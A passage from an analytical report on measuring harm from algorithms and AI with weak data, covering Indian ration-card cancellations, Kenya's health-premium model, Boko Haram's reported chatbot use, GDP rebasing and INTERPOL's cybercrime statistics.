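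The state then began using the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send out. Leakage fell sharply, and so did the amount entitled families received. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that, over the whole sequence, corruption fell but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

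In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argue that public summaries of the study wrongly gave the impression that it contained experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage. They have a point, because leakage fell with the second reform, which had no randomised comparison group. But the dispute is about the benefits of the reforms, and neither side doubts that entitled people lost food.

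The same economists also surveyed a sample of the ration cards that Jharkhand had deleted between 2016 and 2018. The state had called their holders "ghost beneficiaries". According to The Wire, close to 88 per cent of the cards belonged to genuine households.

That is nearly twelve times Telangana's 7.5 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The Jharkhand survey tested the state's claim that the cardholders did not exist. A household can exist and still be too well off to qualify, so 88 per cent is not the rate of wrongful deletion. Telangana's officials checked whether a family met all the rules. The two groups also differ because the economists chose a sample in Jharkhand, while the Telangana families came forward themselves. If the true rate of wrongful cancellation in Telangana were 7.5 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 cancelled cards would have put it between about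 6 and 9 per cent. The 205,734 applications the state processed show only that the rate was at least 2 per cent.

### India had the surveys

Poor statistics don't fully explain these long delays, since India's are stronger than those of most countries where the problem arises. Its national surveys reach hundreds of thousands of households, and its government counts deleted ration cards. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports an official total of 24.9 million since 2020.

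Neither the surveys nor the count showed that entitled families were losing food. The count includes every deletion, right or wrong. The government never released a 2017–18 consumption survey that might have shown poor families eating less, saying its quality was too low. A household survey can establish that a family has no card, but the family may never have had one, or may have lost it because its income rose. To identify wrongful cancellations, interviewers would have to ask whether the state had taken a card away and why, then check whether the reason was true. A country with weak statistics could therefore build surveys and counts as good as India's and still miss cases like the widow's, unless somebody added these questions.

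### Kenya: rebuilding the model

The Kenyan case resembles the invented ministry's more closely. In October 2024 the Social Health Authority (SHA) took over public health insurance. Employers deduct 2.75 per cent of salaried workers' wages for it. About 83 per cent of workers have no payslip, so SHA asks their households some 30 questions about things like the roof, the toilet and the radio, and a model predicts the household's income from the answers. The household pays 2.75 per cent of that predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Economists have used this technique, the proxy means test, since the 1990s. Kenya's version is a linear regression, which adds up a weight for each answer. Statisticians used this method long before it was called AI.

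People complained about SHA's AI system on social media from the start. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) follows Grace, a volunteer health worker who helps dozens of households a week to register in a poor part of Nairobi. She told the reporters that the system charged most of these households 650 shillings a month, which was 10 per cent or more of income for those below the poverty line.

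The Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored worked with The Guardian and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports, which wrote a step-by-step account of the method. In August 2025 the reporters asked SHA for the formula, variables and weights. SHA did not answer until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it named the 43 variables and confirmed that it had built the model from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, but it did not disclose the weights.

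The reporters could calculate the model's error rates themselves because the national statistics office gave them the survey. They fitted the regression to 80 per cent of the households, then compared its predictions for the other 20 per cent with the consumption the survey had measured. (Researchers tested Togo's phone-based aid targeting in a similar way.) Among the poorest households, the rebuilt model overestimated consumption for 80 per cent and was right for 16 per cent. Of the households in the poorest 40 per cent, it ranked 39 per cent too high to be included in that group.

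Some of this error comes with the method. The model explains 66 per cent of the variation in consumption in towns and 46 per cent in the countryside. A regression with imperfect information makes predictions that are too close to the average, and the less variation it explains, the stronger this effect is. SHA's model works in logarithms, so the effect is easy to estimate. For a rural household that consumes 40 per cent of the typical amount, the average prediction will be about 0.4 to the power of 0.46, or 66 per cent of the typical amount, so its bill will be about 1.6 times what it should be. In a town the power is 0.66, the prediction is 55 per cent and the bill is about 1.4 times what it should be. Households that consume 2.5 times the typical amount will, on average, pay too little by the same factors.

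SHA knew about the problem before the launch. The reporters obtained an unpublished report in which IDinsight, a consultancy that SHA had hired, called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". IDinsight found that the survey was out of date and contained too few very poor families. It estimated that its adjustments improved predictions for low-income households by only 7 per cent. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026), a study of how Kenya identifies poor households, also records stakeholders' concern that the test would exclude people.

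David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government chose to put accuracy for the rich first because rich people who pay too little will never report it, while poor people who pay too much can appeal. In effect, the system relied on complaints from the poor to find its errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes the case of Florence Atieno, who struggled with her premium while pregnant. She tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her without giving a reason.

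### What Kenya's official figures can hide

SHA replied to the investigation with its own figures. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that SHA charges 92 per cent of informal households 850 shillings a month or less, with 45 per cent paying between 300 and 500 and 47 per cent between 501 and 850. SHA takes this as evidence that the model favours the poor.

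The bands show what households pay but not what they earn. A premium of 850 shillings implies a predicted income of about 30,900 shillings a month. Africa Uncensored gives the example of a hypothetical farming couple who earn 11,000 shillings but whose income the model predicts to be 18,500. They should pay 303 shillings but would pay 509, which is 68 per cent too much. SHA would count them among the 92 per cent with low premiums. To test its claim, SHA would have to compare premiums with measured incomes for a sample of its members.

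The other official figures are about registration. Kenya's president told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million people had registered. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check, notes that registration does not mean cover. In March 2026 SHA had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them informal, but only 4.8 million active contributors. If all 4.2 million formal members were paying through their employers, only about 600,000 informal members, or one in twenty, were paying. Many people might stop paying for reasons unrelated to the model, including distrust of hospitals or of the government. Still, a figure this low should have prompted a closer look at the premiums. The breakdown of the latest total is on a dashboard the public cannot see.

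The audit has gaps too. SHA may clean the data or adjust the predictions in ways it has not disclosed, and it may or may not have adopted IDinsight's changes. The reporters also tested those changes and found that they left poor households slightly worse off. People fill in SHA's form themselves and may understate what they own, which would lower their bills. Academics at three universities reviewed the rebuilt model, so its errors are probably close to those of the published formula. But the 39 per cent applies to households in a 2021 survey, and nobody knows how many of the families now registered with SHA pay too much.

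### Nigeria: asking the users

A family that loses a benefit at least knows it has lost it. But people attacked by an armed group have no way of knowing whether the group asked a chatbot for advice beforehand, and an army or police report of the attack is unlikely to mention it.

Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria for a Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy study, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She found that both of the movement's main factions were using commercial chatbots in military operations, from planning to the review afterwards. Earlier evidence on terrorists' use of AI had mostly concerned propaganda and recruitment, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

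Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the use of these tools to 2023. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), and the study came out on 10 July 2026, about three years after the use began. Juelich had already spent almost a decade on the subject, she says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and still had to build a great deal of trust to get people to talk. A researcher new to the subject would have needed far longer.

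Interviews are good evidence that members used chatbots, because the interviewees used them or watched others do so. With about two interviews per person, Juelich could return to earlier answers, and she could compare accounts from both factions. But the interviewees had left the group and agreed to talk, and they may misremember, exaggerate or play down their own part. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how much harm the chatbots caused. Boko Haram was raiding villages and setting off bombs long before 2023, and no former fighter can say which attacks would have failed without AI.

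The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers believe a group linked to al-Qaeda in Mali has used AI to help modify drones, and that analysts have found Telegram channels where extremists discuss using AI. This makes it less likely that Juelich's interviewees invented the practice, but it does not help to estimate how common it is.

### How the evidence came together

In the welfare cases, someone who dealt with many families saw a pattern that no single family could see. ASEEM met several families who had lost their rations over cars they didn't own, which made a fault in the matching seem more likely than repeated clerical errors. Grace was in a similar position in Nairobi. Hera Rizwan, investigating facial recognition in an Indian nutrition programme, met excluded people through Neelam, who had worked at a local childcare centre since 2008. People in these positions often notice a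 fault years before any statistician does, and asking them costs little.

A pattern of complaints does not prove that software is responsible, so the investigators also needed documents. In India they used replies to personal data requests and the state's court filings. In Kenya they used SHA's forced disclosure and the leaked consultants' report. Getting such documents is harder to copy elsewhere. India and Kenya both have a law that entitles citizens to official records and a body that hears appeals when an office refuses. Even so, Tapasya won an appeal against the food department in Odisha, travelled there to inspect the files, and never received the copies she had asked for. The invented country has no ombudsman, so an investigator there would depend on a leak.

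When no record shows a harm, someone has to visit the families. Officials or researchers do this through field verification, but India also has a method that gives the job to the community, called the *social audit*. Auditors read out a village's official record, such as a wage sheet or a ration list, and ask the people it names whether each entry is true. They then put the discrepancies to officials at a public meeting. India's rural jobs law of 2005 and its food security law of 2013 both require such audits.

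To audit an algorithm this way, a village would need a list of the families the system removed and the recorded reason for each. Most of the reasons are easy to check in public, since neighbours know, for example, who owns a car. Tapasya did something similar on her own in Odisha. Some local offices had given her lists of thousands of excluded people that didn't show which exclusions were wrong, so she went door to door asking for the people named. A village audit would miss families who never got onto any list, and people may not want to contradict an official or discuss their income in front of the whole village.

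### The charge of drama

Bee's case, in which a rickshaw puller was wrongly recorded as owning a car, proves nothing on its own about the other 1.86 million cancellations. A ministry might object that reporters pick such cases for their drama, and Shrivastava concedes that figures for the total number of errors were hard to find.

Visiting families chosen at random answers the objection. If the invented ministry released its list of dropped families, a team could draw 500 names at random and check each family against the rules. Their estimate of the share entitled would have a margin of error of at most about 4.4 percentage points. Five interviewers, each making ten visits a day, would finish in two weeks. Jharkhand's 88 per cent comes from a check of this kind, and the Kenyan reporters tested their model on households from a representative survey. Telangana's recheck only partly answers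 the objection, because families had to apply. Juelich could not have drawn a random sample, because no list of Boko Haram members exists.

A sample from one system's list gives the error rate for that system, but not the prevalence of such harm across all the systems in a country, because the investigators chose which systems to examine, usually after complaints had reached the press. A system that works well, or harms people without drawing complaints, would not have attracted their attention. The countries are not a random selection either. India and Kenya have newsrooms, courts and information laws that make an investigation possible, and the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit, helped pay for the one in India. South Sudan and Turkmenistan may have fewer harmful systems, or they may have nobody able to look for them.

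Estimating prevalence would require a list of every such system in use and a random sample from it. Tapasya had to compile her own list from press reports and government documents. It had three central government schemes and just over six run by the states, for a country of 1.4 billion people.

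## What GDP and cybercrime figures show about numbers from thin records

The investigations in India and Kenya produced error rates for one system at a time. Ministers, donors and newspapers usually want one figure for a whole country or continent, and somebody generally supplies it. Such a figure is useful only if it has *validity*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A figure can be precise without being valid. If the invented ministry counted exactly how many refused households had complained, the count would still be a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because few of the wrongly refused complain.

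Economists have argued for decades about the validity of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Politicians and lenders watch GDP more closely than any other official statistic, yet Ghana and Nigeria have each revised their GDP estimates upward by more than half in a single announcement.

### GDP and the base year

No statistics office observes a whole economy every year. Occasionally, if it has the money, it runs business and farm censuses and household surveys to work out in detail how much each industry produces. The year it chooses for this is the *base year*. For later years, the office adjusts each industry's base-year value using whatever indicator it has, such as tonnes of cement or, if there is nothing better, population. An industry that barely existed in the base year gets almost no weight, however large it grows. *Rebasing* means repeating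 the detailed work for a more recent year.

The errors tend to be large in the informal sector, where traders, farmers, drivers and craftspeople work without registration and file no accounts, so only a survey can measure their output. Suppose informal trade accounted for 20 of every 100 units of output in the base year, and the statistics office assumes that it grows with the population, at 3 per cent a year. After 17 years the office will estimate it at 33 units. If each trader's sales also grew by 3 per cent a year, the true value is about 55 units, and the published figure is 40 per cent too low even though nobody falsified it.

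Ghana used 1993 as the base year for its GDP figures until November 2010, when it moved to 2006. The new series put GDP 60 per cent higher than the old one (Tribe and Huq, 2019, *Ghana's new national income data series*). The old figures had missed about $13 billion of economic activity. The revision was large enough to move Ghana from the World Bank's low-income group to its lower-middle-income group, although people's actual incomes had not changed.

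Nigeria's statistics office used 1990 as the base year for GDP until April 2014, when it switched to 2010. The resulting increase in GDP is usually given as 89 per cent, but Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria's GDP climbs to $243 billion after rebasing* puts it at 59.7 per cent. The office raised its estimate for 2010 by about 60 per cent and its estimate for 2013 by 89 per cent. The increase was larger for 2013 because the old series understated GDP by more each year as telecoms and other new industries grew.

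Nigeria rebased its GDP again in 2025, using 2019 as the new base year. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, the office used sample censuses of businesses and farms, along with living standards surveys from 2019 and 2023. It also added activities that the old figures had left out, such as digital businesses, small refineries and paid domestic work. Rebasing raised the GDP estimate by 41.7 per cent for 2019 and by 35.4 per cent for 2024.

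The revisions raised livestock by 458 per cent, water transport by 1,367 per cent, and administrative and support services, a category that includes security guards and cleaners, by 3,366 per cent. That last increase implies that the category was about 29 billion naira in the old series, against just over a trillion in the new one. Oil and gas fell from 8.6 to 5.9 per cent of the economy, and real estate rose from 6.2 to 10.8 per cent. The office puts the informal sector at 42.5 per cent of GDP, so a large part of the total still depends on how good and how recent the surveys are.

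According to Africa Check's *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025), an economic adviser to the president had called Nigeria at least a $350 billion economy, but the rebased figure for 2024 was about $243 billion. The rebasing also lowered estimated GDP growth between 2019 and 2024, from the roughly 87 per cent implied by the old series to 78 per cent in money terms, because the revision was smaller for 2024 than for 2019.

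### The quarrel over *Poor Numbers*

The economic historian Morten Jerven made these problems widely known. In *Poor Numbers* (2013), he studied how African statistics offices had estimated GDP since independence and argued that the results were too weak for many of the ways economists and donors used them. In a blog post for the London School of Economics (2013), he wrote that we learn less from Africa's growth and income figures than we would like to think.

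*The problem with African development statistics*, Jerven's article in the statisticians' magazine Significance, briefly explains how old base years distort GDP figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommends a new base year every five years, but only a handful of African countries had one that recent, and the median base year was 2000. Countries with old base years look poorer than they are, and by different amounts, so a ranking of countries by income partly reflects how long ago each one rebased. Growth rates are distorted too, because joining an old series to a new one creates an apparent boom in the year of the switch. Jerven exaggerates slightly when he writes that almost half of Ghana's economy had gone missing. Rebasing raised Ghana's GDP by 60 per cent, which means that the old figure missed 37.5 per cent of the new one. "Almost half" would suit Nigeria, where a rise of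 89 per cent means that 47 per cent was missing.

Many African statisticians were furious about Jerven's book *Poor Numbers*. In September 2013 the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) withdrew its invitation to Jerven to speak in Addis Ababa. He said that South Africa's statistician-general, Pali Lehohla, had threatened to pull South Africa's delegation out of the meeting. The two sides debated in Gaborone in February 2014, for more than three hours according to Addis Standard's *The fight for Africa's statistics narrative*. One speaker asked on whose behalf Jerven was working. Taylor's *Have Morten Jerven and Pali Lehohla made up over "Poor Numbers"?* reports the more substantial objections. Lehohla called the book "misleading" and "selective" because it left out the improvements of the previous ten years. Ben Kiregyera, another senior statistician, said that Jerven had not consulted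 the people who had built Africa's statistical systems.

Lehohla's point about the recent past was fair, and the book hardly mentions his own office, which has a good reputation. The remarks about Jerven's motives had no bearing on whether the base years were old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *African statistics poor numbers and political wrangling* notes that teams at the IMF, the African Development Bank and UNECA itself had reached the same conclusions as Jerven. Two months after Gaborone, Nigeria published its 89 per cent revision, which supported both sides. The old figure was as bad as Jerven had argued, and an African statistics office had found and corrected the error.

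Figures on AI harm can be out of date in the same way as GDP figures with an old base year. Police forces, courts and benefit offices sort cases into categories that mostly predate chatbots and scoring models. If a police form has a code for fraud but none for AI, a scam with a cloned voice is recorded as fraud, and the official number of AI scams is zero. Adding a code for AI makes the number jump. That jump is no more evidence of rising crime than the $13 billion added to Ghana's GDP in 2010 was evidence of growth.

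### When money follows the number

An old base year can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Other figures are wrong because someone benefits from the error, and some of the best evidence of this is about vaccines and schools.

From 2000, Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for every additional child they reported as having received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the governments' counts with household surveys, in which interviewers question mothers and check vaccination cards. In 51 countries, governments had reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated by 2006, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million. At $20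 a child, payments based on the surveys would have been about $150 million.

Part of that gap could be an innocent result of outdated census data. An official coverage rate divides the doses that clinics record by the number of children who should get them, and that number comes from a census that may be ten years old, so errors in the census distort the rate. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) addresses this by comparing DTP3 with the measles vaccine in African countries. The same clinics give both vaccines, and the same census supplies the number of children, but Gavi's bonus applied only to DTP3. After the payments began, the gap between official and survey figures widened more for DTP3 than for measles. Old censuses can't explain that difference, because they would have affected both vaccines.

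They found a similar gap in education. In 2003 Kenya abolished fees in state primary schools and began paying the schools a grant for each pupil. Enrolment rose in the official figures, which come from the schools, but the share of children in school hardly changed in household surveys, which ask families. Here the schools probably misled the government, since the schools, rather than the government, had a reason to report extra pupils.

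National leaders also benefit from high growth figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares reported GDP with night-time light in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Satellites measure the light, so governments can't easily alter the data. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported a larger increase in GDP than democracies did. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent. At that rate, a country growing by 2 per cent a year would report 2.7 per cent, and after twenty years its reported GDP would be about 15 per cent higher than its actual GDP.

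Martínez checked whether differences between countries, including economic structure and statistical capacity, accounted for the result, since autocracies might turn growth into light differently, for example by building more heavy industry. These differences did not explain it. His most persuasive evidence is that the exaggeration appears mainly after countries pass the income ceiling for World Bank loans on very easy terms. Below that ceiling, a government has a reason not to look richer.

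Weak statistics and falsified ones are therefore separate problems. More surveyors and better computers would have helped Ghana in 2009, but they would do little to stop a government from altering the results.

### A ministry that reports on its own model

Suppose a donor asks the invented ministry to report how often its scoring model wrongly drops a family, and makes next year's grant depend on a rate below 2 per cent. The true rate is 5 per cent. A typical district has 8,000 scored families and 400 wrongly dropped ones, but its officer has to report fewer than 160 to meet the target.

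The officer can understate errors without lying if he counts only refusals that families have overturned and requires them to appeal in person within thirty days. If a quarter of the wrongly dropped families appeal successfully, he will report 100 errors, or 1.25 per cent, and the ministry will pass the figure on in good faith. Such figures are probably even easier to distort than the vaccination counts Gavi paid for. An auditor can look for children who were invented to inflate a count, but an official can understate failures just by defining them narrowly and not looking for others. Telangana went further and presented its cancelled ration cards as fraud prevented, which made each wrongful cancellation count as a success.

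The research on vaccines and GDP suggests two ways an outsider could check the ministry's reported error rate. One is to compare it with a household survey, before and after the donor sets its condition. The other is to compare it with the rate of an error that carries no penalty, as the measles vaccine carried no bonus. If the ministry's reported rate of wrongful refusals falls sharply while its reported rate of late payments stays the same, the model may have improved, but a change in reporting is the more likely cause. Checking is also easier when someone outside the agency holds the same information. A wrongful refusal may leave no evidence outside the ministry, whereas a self-driving car crash in America usually leaves some with the police, an insurer or another driver, even though the company has every reason to play it down.

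An honest agency will look worse than a dishonest one under such a rule. The neighbouring ministry may open an appeals desk in every district, publish what it finds, report a rate of 4 per cent and lose its grant.

### INTERPOL's 55 per cent

In August 2026 the most widely repeated statistic on AI and crime in Africa came from INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, which announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". Most readers would take this to mean that police had examined a set of cases and found that AI was used in 55 per cent of them.

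INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), the document behind the announcement, breaks the figure down as "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". This makes more sense as a set of questionnaire answers than as a description of cases, because a single fraud either involves AI or doesn't. The chart beside the breakdown has five options, "Frequently", "Occasionally", "Rarely", "Never" and "Not sure", and gives INTERPOL's survey of its member countries as the source.

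INTERPOL sent the survey to 49 African countries and 36 replied. Probably 17 of them (47 per cent) ticked "Occasionally" and three (8 per cent) ticked "Frequently", which would make 55 per cent the share of responding countries whose police see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. INTERPOL does not say this, but the rounding supports it. Twenty countries out of 36 is 55.6 per cent, which rounds to 56, and no whole number of countries out of 36 rounds to 55. INTERPOL would get 55 by adding the two rounded figures.

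A second chart in the same document shows how present scam centres are in each country, on a scale from "Extremely present" to "Not present at all". The four answers that indicate some presence account for 8, 17, 33 and 14 per cent. These add up to 72 per cent, the share of African countries that INTERPOL reports have scam centres. The AI figure was added up in the same way, but here the total is labelled correctly.

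If the inference is right, the share of cases that involve AI is unknown, and it is probably well below 55 per cent. Suppose that each of the 36 countries has the same number of cases. Suppose also that all cases in the three "Frequently" countries involve AI, and one in twenty in the 16 countries that chose neither of the top two answers. For the overall share to reach 55 per cent, "Occasionally" would have to mean 94 per cent of cases. If it means 5 per cent, "Frequently" means 30 per cent and the rest average 1 per cent, the overall share is about 5 per cent. (The true share could be higher if the countries with frequent use also have most of the cases. The survey gives Seychelles and Nigeria the same weight.)

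Police may also be unable to tell whether a case involved AI. INTERPOL reports that only 22 per cent of digital forensic units have working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and that most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated content. The 22 per cent seems to come from eight of 36 countries describing their own units, so it may be a share of countries rather than units. Either way, most of the respondents who judged how often AI appears in their cases work in systems that rarely have the skills to check. Officers could err in both directions, missing a cloned voice or attributing a well-written phishing message to AI because criminals used to spell badly. INTERPOL calls the 55 per cent a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure. A force that has just heard about deepfakes at a training course might well change its answer from "Rarely" to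 "Occasionally" with no change in its cases.

INTERPOL says it checked the survey against data from security companies to remove reporting bias. Those data are valuable but also biased, because a company detects attacks only where somebody runs its software. One firm, TrendAI, recorded 16,997 ransomware detections in Cabo Verde, which has about half a million people, and 5,822 in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million. South Africa had 92 per cent of the African total. Much of that pattern probably reflects where TrendAI has customers, although criminals also prefer rich targets. INTERPOL attributes Central Africa's low ransomware figures to underreporting.

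The survey is still some evidence that criminals use AI in at least 20 African countries, and it comes from people who handle the cases. But it can't support a claim about how many crimes involve AI.

### Two police operations

According to the same document, reported losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000, and AI-facilitated scams were among the main causes. INTERPOL cites Microsoft's annual report on digital security for these figures. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), which announces that report, credits the World Economic Forum and describes the sums as the total value of cybercrime. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) contains the original numbers and attributes them to INTERPOL.

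INTERPOL was therefore citing its own figures at two removes, and the explanation of what they measured had been dropped along the way. The Forum's version presents them as the results of two police operations, Serengeti and Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL coordinated with its African Union counterpart. It lists losses of $192,976,558 and $484,965,199, and 35,224 and 87,858 victims, respectively. The 2026 document's figures of $192 million, $484 million, 35,000 and 87,000 match these with the last digits cut off instead of rounded. INTERPOL's own announcements at the time had rounded correctly, to nearly $193 million and nearly 88,000 victims.

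An operation of this kind consists of a few months of coordinated raids and investigations, and its totals cover the cases police pursued in that time, including money the suspects may have stolen earlier. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), the announcement of the first Serengeti operation, reports worldwide losses, and one of its cases was a virtual casino in Angola that mainly targeted Brazilians and Nigerians. So the figures don't measure losses for a single year or for Africa alone.

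The rise between the two operations comes from one case, an investment fraud in Zambia. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports that the fraud had 65,000 victims and caused an estimated $300 million in losses. The table shows both operations, an earlier one from 2023, and Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian fraud.

| Operation | Period | Arrests | Victims identified | Losses linked to the cases |
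|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Cyber Surge II | four months from April 2023 | 14 | not given | more than $40 million |
| Serengeti | September–October 2024 | 1,006 | 35,224 | $193 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 | June–August 2025 | 1,209 | 87,858 | $485 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian fraud | June–August 2025 | 1,194 | about 23,000 | about $185 million |

Excluding that fraud, the number of victims and total losses fell. If the Zambian police had finished the case a year earlier, total losses would have been about $493 million in 2024 and $185 million in 2025, and INTERPOL could have announced a drop of more than 60 per cent.

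Police effort changed as well. INTERPOL's *Cybercrime* (2023) reports 14 arrests across 25 countries in that year's operation. Operation Serengeti, a year later, led to over a thousand. An INTERPOL official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that Serengeti's results were a "drastic increase" on earlier operations. The twelvefold rise in recorded losses between 2023 and 2025 is much more likely to reflect better detection by police than a twelvefold rise in cybercrime in Africa.

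The announcements of the two Serengeti operations do not support the claim about AI either. The Zambian fraud, which accounts for the whole increase, drew people into cryptocurrency through large advertising campaigns and a series of apps. INTERPOL does not mention AI in its account of the fraud. The fraudsters may have used AI, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

Carelessness explains the errors at least as well as self-interest does. INTERPOL asks governments for money, so it gains from frightening numbers, and 78 per cent of the agencies in the survey said that their budgets were inadequate. But the 2026 document also contains a mistake that makes INTERPOL look worse. It gives Serengeti 2.0 only 120 arrests instead of 1,209. The total of "more than 1,500" arrests for four operations, which INTERPOL repeated in its press release, seems to include this mistake, since the announced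 figures add up to nearly 2,700. The document carries a notice that nobody has formally edited it.

### From a headline to an incident

OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), published by a respected network of investigative journalists on the day of the announcement, states that AI contributed to 55 per cent of reported incidents. It also gives the number of countries surveyed as 26 instead of 36. Reporters on a deadline had little reason to doubt an INTERPOL press release, and the breakdown that shows the problem is on page 24 of the document.

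The OECD's monitor, AIM, then recorded the story as an AI incident. The summary and justification in the entry, *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*, are both labelled as AI-generated. The justification rules out classifying the event as a hazard on the grounds that the harms are real and not merely possible. The summary also wrongly attributes the whole $484 million to criminals' use of AI, whereas INTERPOL had written that AI-facilitated scams were among the main drivers of the increase in losses.

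AIM has so few African entries that one covering the whole continent and $484 million stands out. That entry also undermines Mengesha and colleagues' proposal to treat these lists as a minimum for the true harm. The proposal works for entries about a particular family or a particular fraud. But $484 million is not the least that AI-enabled crime cost Africans in 2025, because it is the proceeds of every kind of cybercrime in one police operation. Much of that crime may have been committed without AI, and some of it was against people on other continents.

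## Health measurement where most deaths are not registered

Health researchers have long estimated deaths and illness from incomplete records, and they have tested several of their methods against known answers. The tests show how far to trust each method and which ones could detect harm from an AI system, such as clinic software that recommends the wrong treatment.

### How many deaths reach a register

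A family registers a death by reporting it to a government office, which records it and issues a certificate. Ideally, a doctor has certified the cause. Registration differs greatly between the World Health Organization's (WHO) six regions, according to its *Civil registration and vital statistics* (2024).

| WHO region | Births registered | Deaths registered |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 98% | 98% |
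| Americas | 96% | 91% |
| Western Pacific | 91% | 82% |
| South-East Asia | 78% | 61% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 69% | 55% |
| Africa | 44% | 10% |

Regional averages hide large differences in death registration. Most Pacific island countries belong to the Western Pacific region, but the Pacific Community's *Four in five Pacific deaths still go unregistered* (2026) gives a UN estimate that only 19.8 per cent of deaths in the islands are registered.

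The death figures in the table come from an assessment that WHO published in 2020. Africa's 10 per cent is 921,000 registered deaths a year out of an estimated 9,285,000, based on data from 2013 to 2018, according to Down To Earth's *Only 10% deaths in Africa are registered*. Demographers estimate total deaths from censuses and household surveys, and the United States has stopped funding the largest programme of these surveys. Get in the Picture's *Progress Made on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics* (2025), a review of Asia and the Pacific, describes registration rates as only a general indication because the totals are estimates. If Africa had 11 million deaths a year, its rate would be 8.4 per cent.

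A newer WHO assessment looks much better. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Poor Health Data Systems Could Delay Lifesaving Interventions Across Africa* (2026) reports that in 2024, 19 of 40 African countries said authorities were notified of at least 80 per cent of deaths. If those 19 countries had an average share of the region's deaths, authorities would hear of at least 38 per cent of them. Some of the difference may be real progress, but notification is easier to achieve than registration. A village head who tells a clinic about a death has notified an authority, even if no office ever issues a certificate. The figures are also self-reported, and the tally gives small countries the same weight as large ones. allAfrica's *Des morts sans identité, des épidémies sans visage* (2026) reports that the same assessment rated the registration data of six Central African countries, including Cameroon and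 the Democratic Republic of Congo, as unavailable or deficient. *Can Africa's new CRVS decade close the death registration gap?* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that African governments now aim to register 80 per cent of deaths by 2036.

Data on causes of death are even scarcer. Of the 61 million people who died in 2023, WHO received a cause of death for about 21 million and a usefully specific cause for only 12 million, according to its *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) reports that nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death. Even a perfect death certificate would reveal little about AI, because a child who dies of malaria after a chatbot advised the parents to wait would be recorded as a malaria death.

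### Asking the family

When no doctor saw the death, health workers can conduct a *verbal autopsy*, in which an interviewer visits the family weeks or months later and asks standard questions about the final illness, including which symptoms the person had and for how long. Physicians or a computer program then assign a cause (Chandramohan 2011, *Validation and validity of verbal autopsy procedures*). Bauni, Ndila and colleagues (2011), in *Validating physician-certified verbal autopsy and probabilistic modeling (InterVA) approaches to verbal autopsy*, tested InterVA, a program that costs less than using physicians, in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast.

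InterVA uses a table of how common each cause of death is and how often each symptom occurs with it. Suppose pneumonia causes 30 per cent of deaths in an area, malaria 20 per cent and other causes 50 per cent. Suppose families report a cough in 90 per cent of pneumonia deaths, 30 per cent of malaria deaths and 20 per cent of deaths from other causes. Out of 100 deaths, 27 will be from pneumonia with a cough, 6 from malaria with a cough and 10 from other causes with a cough. If the family reports a cough, the probability of pneumonia is 27 out of 43, or 63 per cent. The program updates the probabilities in this way for each answer.

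*Performance of InterVA for assigning causes of death to verbal autopsies* tested the program on deaths in several countries for which the cause met strict clinical criteria. After correction for chance, InterVA was right for 24 per cent of adults, 25 per cent of children and 6 per cent of newborns. Its errors on individuals did not cancel out, so its estimates of the share of deaths from each cause were also poor. They scored 0.55 for adults, 0.50 for children and 0.40 for newborns, on a scale where 1 is perfect and assigning causes at random scores about 0.63. Physicians who read the interviews did much better.

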